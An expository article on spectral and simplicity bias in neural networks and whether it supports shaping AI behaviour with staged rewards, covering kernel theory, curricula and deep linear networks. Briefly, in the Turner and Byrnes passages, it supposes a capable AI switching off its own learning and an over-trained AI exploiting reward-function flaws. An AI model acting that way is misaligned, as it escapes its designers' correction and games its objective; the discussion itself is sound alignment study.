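# Spectral and simplicity bias: do neural networks learn coarse structure before fine detail, and does this support shaping behaviour with staged rewards?

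## The order of learning and the sculpting picture of reward

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying parts. It is one form of simplicity bias, the broader tendency of networks to learn simple functions first, or to settle on them. Researchers took up both subjects to explain why networks with far more adjustable weights than training examples usually predict well on new data, even though they can memorise almost anything. The order of learning also matters for AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. The sculpting picture is the hope that, if networks learn coarse structure first, a designer can work as a sculptor does, using broad rewards early in training to set an AI system's general behaviour and more exact rewards later to refine it.

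In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) trained a network to reproduce the sum of two sine waves, a slow one with frequency 4 and a fast ripple with frequency 14. After 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network's output followed the slow wave but lacked the ripple. It matched the whole curve only after about 22,000 epochs. The target contained both waves throughout training, and nothing in the instructions put the slow one first.

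Training of this kind needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. A common choice is the squared error, L(w) = ½ Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))², where w is the network's weights, f(xᵢ; w) is its output on example i, and yᵢ is the correct output. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, w ← w − η∇L(w), each in the direction that reduces it fastest. The learning rate, η, sets the step size. The frequency of a function is how rapidly it rises and falls as its input changes. For a function of many inputs, such as the pixels of an image, high frequency means that a small change in the input can change the output a lot.

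In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward, a score for what it does, instead of from right answers. It chooses actions using a rule called a policy, which in modern systems is a network. Many methods also train a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train one, moves the estimate for a state s towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward for the latest action, s′ is the next state, V is the network's own current estimate, and γ discounts later rewards.

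### Three claims under one name

"Simplicity bias" covers at least three claims, and writers often cite evidence for one in support of another. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) remarks that the literature uses "several inequivalent notions of simplicity". An appendix to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), for example, puts two different claims under one heading. One is that two-layer networks rely on a few directions of the input, which concerns the result of training, and the other is that transformers tend to learn low-order interactions before higher-order ones, which concerns the order of learning.

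Spectral bias is a version of the claim that networks learn simple things first, where simple means low-frequency. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues named it in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). They trained a network on a sum of ten waves and, in one version, made the fastest wave ten times as tall as the slowest. The network still fitted the slow waves first, even though missing the fastest wave added a hundred times as much to the squared-error loss as missing the slowest.

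A network can learn simple structure first and still end up with a complex solution. Basri and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits after changing half of the labels at random. Accuracy on clean test images first rose sharply, as the network learned the real pattern, and then fell as it memorised the false labels. Stopping the training early would have kept the simple solution.

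The claim about endings therefore needs its own evidence, and there is some. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which networks could use either of two features to classify the data. A single straight cut separates the classes along one feature, while along the other, a "3-slab" feature, the classes lie in alternating bands. Networks relied on the straight-cut feature even when it left a smaller margin between the classes, which one would expect to make it the worse choice. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) defines the bias as a tendency to prefer simple functions "even before training", meaning that random weights already tend to produce them.

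How simple the final solution is also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a network minimises the combined length of two descriptions, one of its rule and one of whatever the rule fails to predict. With little data, a short, crude rule gives the smallest total. As data accumulate, a complex feature eventually shortens the description of the errors by more than it lengthens the rule. The theory therefore predicts that the learner switches to the complex feature from a simple shortcut (a feature that predicts the labels but that the designer did not intend). More data can also make the learner less reliable, when the complex feature it switches to is itself an unreliable cue from the environment.

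Distributional simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to use simple statistics of their training data before complicated ones. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. Image classifiers first use differences between the average images of each class, then covariances (how pairs of pixels vary together), and later higher-order structure. The predictions of language models track the frequencies of single words very early in training, then of word pairs, then of triples. Biderman and colleagues hold that neither bias is a simple generalisation of the other, since spectral bias concerns the frequencies of the learned function and distributional simplicity bias concerns the statistical moments of the data. They suggest that the two may have a common cause, because networks may just learn whatever patterns occur most often, and nature may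 favour patterns that are both smooth and statistically simple.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, by Belrose and colleagues (2024), tests the claim with artificial data that share the low-order statistics of the real training set but are otherwise as random as possible. Networks do well on these data early in training and later lose that ability, though their accuracy on real data need not fall. This finding fits poorly with the image of a sculptor adding detail to a rough form, because further training can change how a network uses the coarse information it learned first, even when the objective stays the same.

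Simplicity bias, as a claim about what a network ends up learning, also fits poorly with the sculpting picture. Once a network has settled on a simple feature that already predicts the reward, little error is left to drive it towards a more complex one, which is a reason to expect later refinement to stall.

### Clay and chisel

The psychologist B. F. Skinner compared reward to sculpting long before the work on spectral bias. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he wrote that operant conditioning, the strengthening of behaviour by its consequences, "shapes behavior as a sculptor shapes a lump of clay". His example was a pigeon that must learn to peck a spot on the wall of its cage. The trainer first gives it food for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving slightly towards it, then for positions closer and closer to it, then for moving its head slightly forward, and finally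 only for touching the spot with its beak. A hungry bird that knew its surroundings usually learned to peck the spot in two or three minutes. A trainer who waited for a complete peck before giving any food might wait for hours, days or weeks.

This procedure is shaping, which *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* (2020) defines as "the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response". The same article traces the word to Skinner's "How to Teach Animals", which also uses the clay image. In the 1953 passage, Skinner argued that one can trace the finished act back to shapeless behaviour in steps as small as one likes. He admitted that the peck itself is an exception, since it tends to appear all at once, as a ready-made unit. He also separated how behaviour is "acquired" from how it is "refined", which is the closest he came to distinguishing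 coarse from fine. In his account, the order of learning comes from the trainer, not from any tendency of the pigeon to learn broad movements before precise ones.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner replaced the clay metaphor with one of carving, writing that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He was arguing against the common habit of treating reward as the thing a trained agent wants. In his view, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. For example, an agent that receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin becomes more disposed to notice rubbish and bin it, but need not come to care about reward. Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward.

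His later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) argues that a reward function does not have to describe the behaviour the designer wants in the end, just as a chisel does not have to resemble the statue. A dog trainer who wants the dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Turner judges a schedule of rewards by the whole sequence of changes it produces. He emphasises early and middle training because a very capable system late in training might be able to switch off its own learning, and then the reward would make no difference. This reason is unrelated to whether networks learn coarse structure before fine detail.

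In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes asks how long reward should keep shaping an AI's desires. He considers a hypothetical artificial general intelligence, built somewhat like a brain, in which temporal-difference learning keeps adjusting the system's desires to match the reward function more closely. Over-sculpting continues this adjustment until the system exploits mistakes in the reward function. Under-sculpting stops it sooner, but the system's desires then depend on what it happened to learn first, and the concepts behind them may generalise in unexpected ways when circumstances change.

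None of the three bases the sculpting picture on spectral bias. Turner's first essay comes closest, in a footnote that quotes another essay on the mathematics of which behaviours a network learns quickly. The quoted passage says that networks more quickly learn behaviours similar to those they have already acquired. This concerns familiarity rather than simplicity, since a familiar behaviour can be very intricate. Byrnes considers the idea that early updates might capture a simple intended aim and later ones the flaws of the reward, but he doubts it. Using the evidence on spectral bias to support the sculpting picture is therefore a further inference that needs its own justification.

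### The inference in four premises

The inference needs all of the following.

1. On a fixed target, networks fit coarse structure before fine detail.
2. The same order holds when a network learns from reward.
3. A signal that a designer calls broad is also coarse for the network.
4. Later signals refine what earlier signals built. They do not erase it, and it does not block them.

The premise about fixed targets has the most support. For example, *Spectral Reach* (2026) reports that, in scaling experiments, learning moves from a network's dominant modes (the independent components of a function that it learns fastest) into the long tail of slow ones, and that larger models get further into the tail. The restriction to fixed targets matters because Rahaman and colleagues assume a target that does not change when they derive how fast the error shrinks at each frequency.

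Learning from reward violates that assumption. In temporal-difference learning, the target r + γV(s′) includes the network's own estimate, so it changes as the network learns. The agent's policy also determines which states it visits, so the training data change too. Even where networks still learn coarse structure before fine detail, this may be a drawback. According to a summary on the website of IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, work on Fourier feature networks treats spectral bias in value functions as a defect and reports faster learning on control tasks after a one-line change to overcome it.

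A signal that seems broad to a person may not be coarse for the network. A reward of one point for winning a game of chess is a very broad instruction, but it is jagged as a function of the board position, since moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss. Rahaman and colleagues showed more cleanly that a signal's apparent coarseness can differ from its coarseness for the network. They placed their data along a flower-shaped curve and trained a network to learn waves that ran along it. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the fast waves, because a function that oscillates quickly along a winding curve can vary slowly across the plane containing the curve. The design of the network also matters. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022), networks built from the common ReLU and tanh units showed spectral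 bias, but networks built from "hat" units, whose response is a small triangular bump, did not. Coarseness therefore depends on the signal, the data and the network together, and a designer cannot judge it from the reward function alone.

On refinement, Skinner himself warns that behaviour depends on its current consequences and changes when they change. For example, a passenger acquires sea legs on a ship and loses them again on land.

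### Natural and imposed order

In the sine-wave example at the start, the order of learning arises naturally under a single fixed objective, whereas sculpting with rewards imposes an order by changing the objective partway through. The two can look alike because the coarse behaviour appears first in both, but they differ in what happens to that behaviour afterwards.

Suppose someone trains a network on the slow wave alone and later switches to a new target. If the new target is the slow wave plus the ripple, the loss still penalises any departure from the slow wave, and the second phase works much as the late epochs did for Basri and colleagues. If the new target is the ripple alone, the slow wave is now an error, and gradient descent will remove it, quickly if spectral bias holds. The network keeps what it learned first when the later objective still rewards it. This happens automatically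 under a fixed objective, but when a designer changes the reward in stages, the later rewards must be designed to preserve the earlier learning. Shaping theorems give the exact conditions under which adding a reward as guidance leaves the best policy unchanged.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters acquire skills in much the same order, even across different model families and training data. A designer cannot infer from this natural order what would happen if they imposed a different one.

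In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to study the order in which networks learn images and the effect of imposing an order. They counted an image as learned at the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly. Under ordinary training, similar networks learned the images in a similar order. Wu and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum. They then imposed explicit curricula, starting with a subset of the images and adding the rest in stages. Starting with the hardest images made networks learn difficult ones sooner. In standard training, starting with either the hardest or the easiest images made almost no difference to final accuracy, but starting with the easiest did help when training time was short or the labels contained errors. A designer can evidently change what a network learns first without much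 changing its final accuracy.

Sometimes the imposed order does affect the final result, and makes it worse. The blog post *side quests in curriculum learning and regularization* (2025) describes a small network that was meant to arrange colours on a smooth sphere in its internal representation. When training began with only six colours, the arrangement became misshapen as new ones were added, whereas training with all the colours from the start produced a smooth arrangement across different random seeds. The post attributes the failure to early connections that fitted the six colours and were hard to change later. This is one informal experiment, but it shows early training interfering with later refinement.

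Both studies changed only which examples the network trained on at each stage, and by the end it was training on the full set. A staged reward can also change what counts as success. Skinner's pigeon avoided the worst effects of such a change because a bird cannot peck the spot without first turning towards it and walking over. Food for pecking therefore continued to reward those earlier steps.

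## Theory with fixed features: why low frequencies are fitted first

The best-supported premise, that networks fit coarse structure before fine detail on a fixed target, also has the clearest theory. For very wide networks, one can calculate the order of learning almost exactly using the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). The kernel measures how much correcting a network's output on one input changes its output on another.

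### From gradient steps to separate modes

Suppose gradient descent takes one small step to raise the output on a single example x′. The weights move along ∇f(x′), the direction in which that output rises fastest. Other outputs move too, because they all depend on the same weights. For a small step, the output at x changes in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

and this product is the neural tangent kernel. When K(x, x′) is large, training on x′ moves the output at x a long way. When it is zero, training on x′ leaves the output at x alone.

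Under the squared-error loss, each example pushes the weights in proportion to its own error, e(xⱼ) = f(xⱼ) − yⱼ. Adding up the pushes gives

de(x)/dt = − Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) e(xⱼ),

where t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. In an ordinary network K changes as the weights change, which makes the equation hard to solve. Jacot and colleagues proved that K becomes constant as the layers become infinitely wide. It then depends only on the depth of the network, the type of unit and the spread of the random starting weights. Each weight barely moves, but there are so many of them that the output can still change a great deal. This is the kernel regime.

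With K constant, the equation is linear and splits into independent parts. The values of K for all pairs of training examples form a symmetric matrix. Such a matrix has eigenvectors, which are patterns of values across the examples that the matrix only rescales. The scaling factor λᵢ of pattern i is its eigenvalue, and each pattern is one mode of the function. If cᵢ is the amount of mode i in the error, then dcᵢ/dt = −λᵢcᵢ, and the solution is

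cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) exp(−λᵢt).

The error in each mode shrinks at its own rate, independently of the others. Cutting it to 1% of its starting size takes a time of ln(100)/λᵢ, or about 4.6/λᵢ. For modes with eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the remaining error is as follows.

| Training time | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 50 | about 0% | 0.7% | 61% |
| 500 | about 0% | about 0% | 0.7% |
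| Time to reach 1% | 4.6 | 46 | 461 |

At time 50 the network has fitted the first two modes, but more than half of the error in the third remains. The spread of the eigenvalues produces these stages without an imposed schedule.

The fraction of an error that training removes in each unit of time does not depend on the error's starting size. This fits the finding by Rahaman and colleagues that increasing the amplitude of the highest-frequency wave did not make the network learn it earlier in the order.

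Jacot and colleagues calculated eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits, using a network with 10,000 units per layer. The largest was 0.0457 and belonged to a nearly constant function. The next two were 0.00108 and 0.00078. By the formula, the network would cut the error in the constant part to 1% of its starting value in about 100 units of time, but would need about 4,300 and 5,900 units for the other two. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to stop training early, since the modes with small eigenvalues are typically noisier.

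The solution also has a form that describes the outputs themselves. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, wrote it as

f(t) = exp(−Kt) f(0) + (1 − exp(−Kt)) y,

where f(0) is the vector of starting outputs and y the vector of correct ones. In each mode, the output is a blend of where it started and where it should end, and the share of the target grows at the rate λᵢ.

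### Why smooth functions have large eigenvalues

Multiplying a pattern by the kernel matrix replaces its value at each input with a weighted sum of its values at all the inputs. In common networks, the matrix's entries are largest for pairs of similar inputs, so each sum depends mostly on neighbouring inputs. If the pattern varies slowly, its values at these neighbours are nearly the same and add up, which gives a large eigenvalue. If it varies quickly, neighbouring peaks and troughs mostly cancel, so the eigenvalue is small.

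A gradient step that raises the output at one input also raises it at nearby inputs. If the target is smooth, those outputs need to rise too, so the updates from neighbouring examples reinforce each other. Most of the updates cancel if the target is jagged, because neighbouring outputs need to move in opposite directions.

*Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) studies a simple network with inputs between 0 and 1. Applying the network's kernel to a function amounts to integrating the function four times, subject to conditions at the two ends of the interval. Each integration of sin(kx) divides its height by k, so four integrations divide it by k⁴. Doubling the frequency of a wave therefore makes it sixteen times slower to learn, apart from the effect of the end conditions.

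How quickly the eigenvalues fall with frequency depends on the network's design. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), they fall as a power of the frequency in networks of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones), but exponentially in networks of perfectly smooth units. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) reports a measured decay of k^−2.01, where k is the frequency, and describes this as the theoretical value for smooth units. The papers conflict on smooth units, but in both, the network fits high frequencies last.

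### Evenly spread data

The eigenvalues have exact formulas when the training inputs are spread evenly over a circle or a sphere. Basri and colleagues derived these for a network with one layer of ReLU units. K then depends only on the angle between two inputs, so the modes on a circle are sine and cosine waves. On a sphere they are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of those waves.

On the circle, the eigenvalue for an odd frequency k of 3 or more is 1/(π²k²). For even frequencies it is (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²), which is nearly the same when k is large. Learning time therefore grows as k². One exception is that the k = 1 component is learned faster than a constant function, because its eigenvalue is about 0.23 rather than 0.18.

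To test the prediction, Basri and colleagues trained networks on one wave at a time until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. For inputs on a circle, the training time grew with frequency k as k to the power 1.94 in the shallow network that the theory describes. The exponent was the same in a network with five hidden layers, and 2.11 in one with ten hidden layers and skip connections, which carry signals past some of the layers. On an ordinary sphere, the theory predicts an exponent of roughly 3, and the measured values ranged from 2.74 to 3.13. The exponent is about equal to the number of input coordinates, so doubling the frequency multiplies the learning time by about 4 on a circle and 8 on a sphere, and would multiply it by about 1,000 with ten coordinates.

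The formula accounts for only part of the difference in learning time between the two sine waves in Basri and colleagues' example. It predicts that the wave of frequency 14 takes about 15 times as long to learn as the wave of frequency 4, but the network took about 440 times as long to fit the whole curve as to fit the slower wave. The two fits may not have been equally accurate, so the example is better evidence that the lower frequency is learned first than of how much longer the higher one takes.

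Basri and colleagues also found that networks without a bias term, an adjustable constant that each unit adds to its weighted input, cannot learn some low frequencies at all. Earlier theory had left this term out. Without it, the eigenvalue of every odd frequency from 3 upwards is exactly zero. A ReLU unit without a bias computes max(0, w·x), which equals half of w·x plus half of |w·x|. The w·x part is a wave of frequency 1, and |w·x| has the same value at opposite points of the circle, so it contains only even frequencies. No sum of such units can therefore produce a wave of frequency 3. When Basri and colleagues fitted a network of this kind to 51 points on the curve cos(3θ), it matched the points using even frequencies but was badly wrong between them. The same type of network learned cos(4θ), a faster wave, without difficulty. The eigenvalue sets the order in which frequencies are learned,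 and frequency is a good guide to the eigenvalue only in some networks.

Cao, Fang and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of the result for networks of finite width and a finite number of examples. Take the modes with the largest eigenvalues, down to some eigenvalue λ. After T steps, the part of the error that lies in these modes is at most

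2(1 − λ)ᵀ × its starting size + ε,

where ε is a small number that one can choose in advance. The theorem holds with high probability if there are enough examples and units, and the required numbers rise as λ and ε shrink. It does not assume that the target is smooth. A fairly narrow network, which could never fit the whole target, can still learn its coarse modes quickly.

For evenly spread inputs, Cao and colleagues also improved the eigenvalue estimate for high-dimensional data such as images. If the dimension d is much larger than the degree k of a spherical harmonic (the counterpart of frequency), the eigenvalue is at least of the order of d to the power 1 − k. With d = 100, going from degree 2 to degree 4 reduces this lower bound by a factor of 10,000. With such high-dimensional inputs, a network in the kernel regime may be unable to learn anything beyond the simplest structure.

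Cao and colleagues then trained networks with 4,096 units on mixtures of degrees 1, 2 and 4. The error in each part disappeared in that order, even when the degree-4 part was five times as large as the degree-1 part. The order was also the same for three kinds of unevenly spread inputs, for which spherical harmonics are no longer the exact modes.

### What counts as coarse

Real training data are denser in some regions than in others, so a network can learn fine detail in a dense region before coarse structure in a sparse one. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, found that the time to learn a wave of frequency k near a given input grows as kᵈ/p, where d is the number of input coordinates and p is the local density of the data. On a circle, where d = 2, a wave of frequency 2 in a sparse region takes as long to learn as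 a wave of frequency 8 in a region sixteen times as dense. In one of their experiments, the network needed 40 epochs to fit the low-frequency wave where data were sparse, and by then it had fitted most of the high-frequency wave where data were dense. Within each region, it still learned coarse structure first. A system trained in this way could learn the details of common situations before the general structure of rare ones.

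The direction in which a function varies matters as well. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, approximated the modes for real images by polynomials along the directions in which the images vary. If γᵢ is the variance of the data along direction i, and a polynomial has degree αᵢ in that direction, its eigenvalue is about

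c × γ₁^α₁ × γ₂^α₂ × …,

where c depends on the kernel and the total degree. Suppose that the variance is 1 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and that c is the same for degrees one and two. A curved, degree-two function of the first direction then has an eigenvalue of 1, while a straight-line function of the second has an eigenvalue of only 0.1. The network learns the curve ten times faster than the line. Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation only for limiting cases with normally distributed data, but it was also accurate for several sets of real images. They found the same order in networks whose features did change during training, which suggests that it is not confined to the kernel regime.

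In some networks, the modes are not sine waves. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) studies neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input and return another, such as the solution of a physical equation. Modes with more high-frequency content still took longer to learn. In some of the models, however, each mode mixed many frequencies, so above the lowest frequencies the error fell at the same rate for every sine wave. Measuring only sine waves would have shown almost no spectral bias in those models, although they were still learning their modes one after another.

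Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, trace the modes back to the untrained network. They prove that for extremely wide and deep networks with suitably tuned starting weights, K is proportional to the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs. The speed of learning therefore depends on which inputs the network responds to similarly before training. This complicates reward design, because two situations that look alike to a person may produce quite different responses in the network.

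The order in which frequencies are fitted also depends on the loss. In *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022) replaced the squared error with a loss that weights errors by frequency. Each weight multiplies the rate at which the error at that frequency decays. If the eigenvalue of frequency k falls as k⁻ᵈ and the weight is k²ˢ, the rate varies as k²ˢ⁻ᵈ. Setting s to d/2 makes errors at all high frequencies decay at about the same rate, and a larger s makes the network fit fine detail first. Yu and colleagues could therefore strengthen, cancel or reverse the usual order without changing the target or the network.

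### A bound for networks of any width

Rahaman and colleagues gave another argument for spectral bias that does not need K to be constant. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each, so its graph is made of flat pieces joined at creases, where the slope changes suddenly. They calculated the Fourier transform of such a function, which gives the strength of each frequency in it. For d-dimensional inputs, the strength at frequency k falls as 1/kᵈ⁺¹ in almost every direction, but it can fall as slowly as 1/k² in directions perpendicular to the creases.

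The bound also contains a factor that depends on the weights. This factor is at most the number of flat pieces multiplied by the function's steepest slope, which is limited by the size of the weights. Rahaman and colleagues argue that strong high frequencies can appear only late in training because gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually. They also showed that, for a fixed target, the error at frequency k changes at a rate of order k^(−Δ) at most, where Δ lies between 1 and d depending on the frequency's direction.

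Unlike the kernel theory, this argument covers networks of any width and depth, but its conclusion is weaker. It gives only an upper bound on how fast high frequencies can grow, which does not determine when a network learns them or prove that it must learn low frequencies quickly.

The bound applies to the frequencies of the network as a function of its whole input space. These can differ from the frequencies along the data, as they did on the flower-shaped curve. Rahaman and colleagues relate the two by l = Jk, where k is the frequency in the input space, l is the frequency along the data, and J measures how fast the input coordinates change as one moves along the data. Adding petals to the flower increases J, so the same low frequencies in the input space can produce higher frequencies along the curve.

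### Where the exponential formula stops applying

The formula is exact only for infinite width, and the theorems for finite networks require very large widths. Basri and colleagues based their predictions on a theorem in which the number of units must grow at least as the seventh power of the number of examples, so doubling the data requires at least 128 times as many units. Their shallow networks followed the predicted times closely with far fewer units than the theorem requires, using 4,000 units for 1,001 examples.

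Narrower networks depart from the theory. When Jacot and colleagues trained networks of different widths towards a target that differed from the starting function in a single mode, the wider ones stayed closer to the predicted straight path. The narrower ones learned faster than predicted, probably because their kernels grew during training. Lee and colleagues proved that the gap between a wide network and its linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width, if the learning rate is small enough. Basri and colleagues left open whether the theory applies to large practical systems, and Cao and colleagues left extending it beyond the kernel regime to future work.

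The separation into modes with fixed rates also needs the squared-error loss. Lee and colleagues showed that wide networks behave as linear models under other losses too, but the simple exponential solution no longer applies. Low frequencies may well still be fitted first. When Basri and colleagues trained a deep network with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, learning time still rose steeply with frequency k, as k to the power 2.34. The method of descent seems to matter less. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* finds that high frequencies are still learned more slowly with Adam, a popular method that rescales the step for each weight separately.

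Finally, the derivation assumes that the training inputs and their correct outputs don't change. Temporal-difference learning follows a similar linear equation when its inputs are fixed, but a different matrix replaces K because the target includes the network's own estimates.

### What the theory implies for a staged target

A designer who follows the sculpting picture changes the target on purpose, and the equations still apply if the inputs stay the same. Each stage follows Lee and colleagues' solution, starting from the outputs at the end of the previous stage.

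Suppose the network's outputs start at zero and it is trained in two stages on the three modes with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01. For the first 10 units of time, the target contains only the coarse mode. After that it contains all three. The coarse mode has the same target in both stages, so its error falls to 1% at time 4.6, as it would without staging. The other two modes have a target of zero in the first stage, and their outputs are already zero, so they don't change. Their full error appears at time 10 and only then begins to shrink, so both finish 10 units late. The middle mode's error reaches 1% at time 56 instead of 46, and the slowest mode's at 471 instead of 461.

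A coarse first stage therefore has no benefit and delays learning of the fine part by the length of the stage. The equations don't connect one mode to another, so learning the coarse part first doesn't help with the fine part, whereas a sculptor has to shape a head before carving its nose.

The equations also show how long a mistake learned in the first stage would last. If the first target contained a false component in the coarse mode, the network would learn nearly all of it in 10 units, but would need only 4.6 units to remove 99% of it once the target changed. If the false component were in the slowest mode, the network would learn less than a tenth of it in the first stage, but would need about 225 further units to reduce that part to 1% of the full component. In the kernel regime, a network unlearns fastest what it learned fastest, so gross behaviour set by an early reward would be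 the easiest part for a later reward to overwrite.

If the second stage includes every input from the first, then with enough training the first stage stops affecting even the predictions for new inputs. Gradient descent changes the function by adding a sum of bumps K(x, xⱼ), one for each training input xⱼ. When all the eigenvalues are positive, only one set of bump heights fits the final target exactly, so training ends with those heights regardless of the first stage. If some inputs are dropped after the first stage, their bumps can remain where the later data do not correct them.

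These conclusions match Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur's finding that the order of examples made almost no difference to final accuracy in standard training. They do not match the result from the small network that started with only six colours and later arranged colours on a misshapen sphere. The other colours were added before training finished, so a fixed-feature network trained to the end should have shown no trace of having started with six.

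By the same equations, a different kind of staging can save time. Suppose the first-stage target has the coarse mode at its true size but the slowest mode at ten times its true size. The network's output in the slowest mode then reaches the true size after about 10.5 units, and the designer can switch to the correct target. This saves about 450 units, but the designer has to emphasise the fine detail first, and to know in advance what it is and how fast the network learns it.

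If learning coarse structure first has any benefit, or any harm beyond the delay, the cause must be something this theory leaves out. One candidate is that features change during training in ordinary networks. If the first stage alters K, it can raise or lower the eigenvalues of later modes, making fine detail easier or harder to learn. Another candidate is noise, because the derivation assumes a correct target and an exact gradient. Wu and colleagues found that starting with easy examples did help when some labels were wrong.

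The derivation assumes that the training data already exist, but a reinforcement learning agent must explore, because it collects its own data by acting. Giving Skinner's hungry pigeon food for turning towards the spot helped because turning brought it closer to pecking the spot. Until it pecked, a reward for pecking alone had no behaviour to strengthen.

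## Theory with learned features: patterns acquired one at a time

In most networks, features change during training, which the kernel regime leaves out. The simplest model that includes this change is a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no non-linear units. With two layers, its output is y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ holds the weights from the input x to the hidden layer and W₂ those from the hidden layer to the output. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the second layer changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other.

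### One S-curve for each pattern

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the course of training in such networks. They took the correlations between inputs and correct outputs and split them into independent patterns, which are the modes of this network. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together in the training data. Let a be the weight from a pattern's inputs to the hidden layer and b the weight from there to its outputs. Gradient descent gives

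τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is one over the learning rate. The product u = ab is the amount of the pattern that the network has learned, and it ends at s. If a and b start out equal, the two equations combine into

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is very slow when u is near zero, because u is a factor in the rate. It speeds up as u rises and slows again as u approaches s, which produces an S-curve. Starting from u₀, the network learns half of the pattern in time (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀). For u₀ = 0.001, the times are as follows.

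| Share of the pattern learned | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76τ | 2.35τ |
| 50% | 1.04τ | 3.45τ |
| 90% | 1.31τ | 4.55τ |

By the time the network has learned 90% of the strong pattern, it has learned little more than 1% of the weak one. A linear network with a single layer of weights would learn half of each after about 0.69τ.

Making a component of the target larger moves it earlier in the learning order in a deep linear network, because s is the size of that component, but not in the kernel regime. If real networks behave like deep linear ones, a designer can influence what a network learns first just by changing how much each part of the reward counts.

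The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, small starting weights, and patterns that do not compete for the same hidden units. Saxe and colleagues also simulated networks with small random starting weights, where the patterns do compete. Learning was somewhat slower, but the curves kept their shape. A network of non-linear tanh units gave similar curves, though Saxe and colleagues expected this to depend on the task. The size of the starting weights strongly affects the timing. Starting from u₀ = 0.000001 changes the half-way times to 1.90τ and 6.91τ, which doubles the gap between the two patterns.

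### Why animals come before birds

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the same model to explain why children, and many networks, learn broad categories before narrow ones. A small example like the paper's has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. Each item is represented by a pattern with a 1 for every property it has and a 0 for every property it lacks.

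| Pattern | Strength | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| What all four share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45τ |

The distinction between animals and plants is stronger because it explains more of the data. It accounts for which items move and which have roots, and partly for which fly or have bark, whereas the distinction between canary and salmon concerns only flying and swimming. Saxe and colleagues proved that broader distinctions are also stronger in data generated from a branching family tree in which properties occasionally mutate along the branches.

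Between stages, the network makes errors that nothing in the data supports. In the example, its output for "a salmon can fly" should stay at 0, but it rises to about 0.38 as the network learns that salmon are animals, then falls once the network separates salmon from canaries. A single-layer network never does this. The coarse stage can therefore make the network worse at particular cases while its total error falls.

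The network learns stronger patterns first, even when they are narrower. If birds and fish have opposite properties instead of just different ones, the distinction between them becomes stronger and the broader category of animals becomes weaker, so the network can learn to tell birds from fish before it learns the category of animals. When items lie on a ring and neighbours share properties, the patterns are waves and the lowest-frequency wave is the strongest, so the same rule produces spectral bias.

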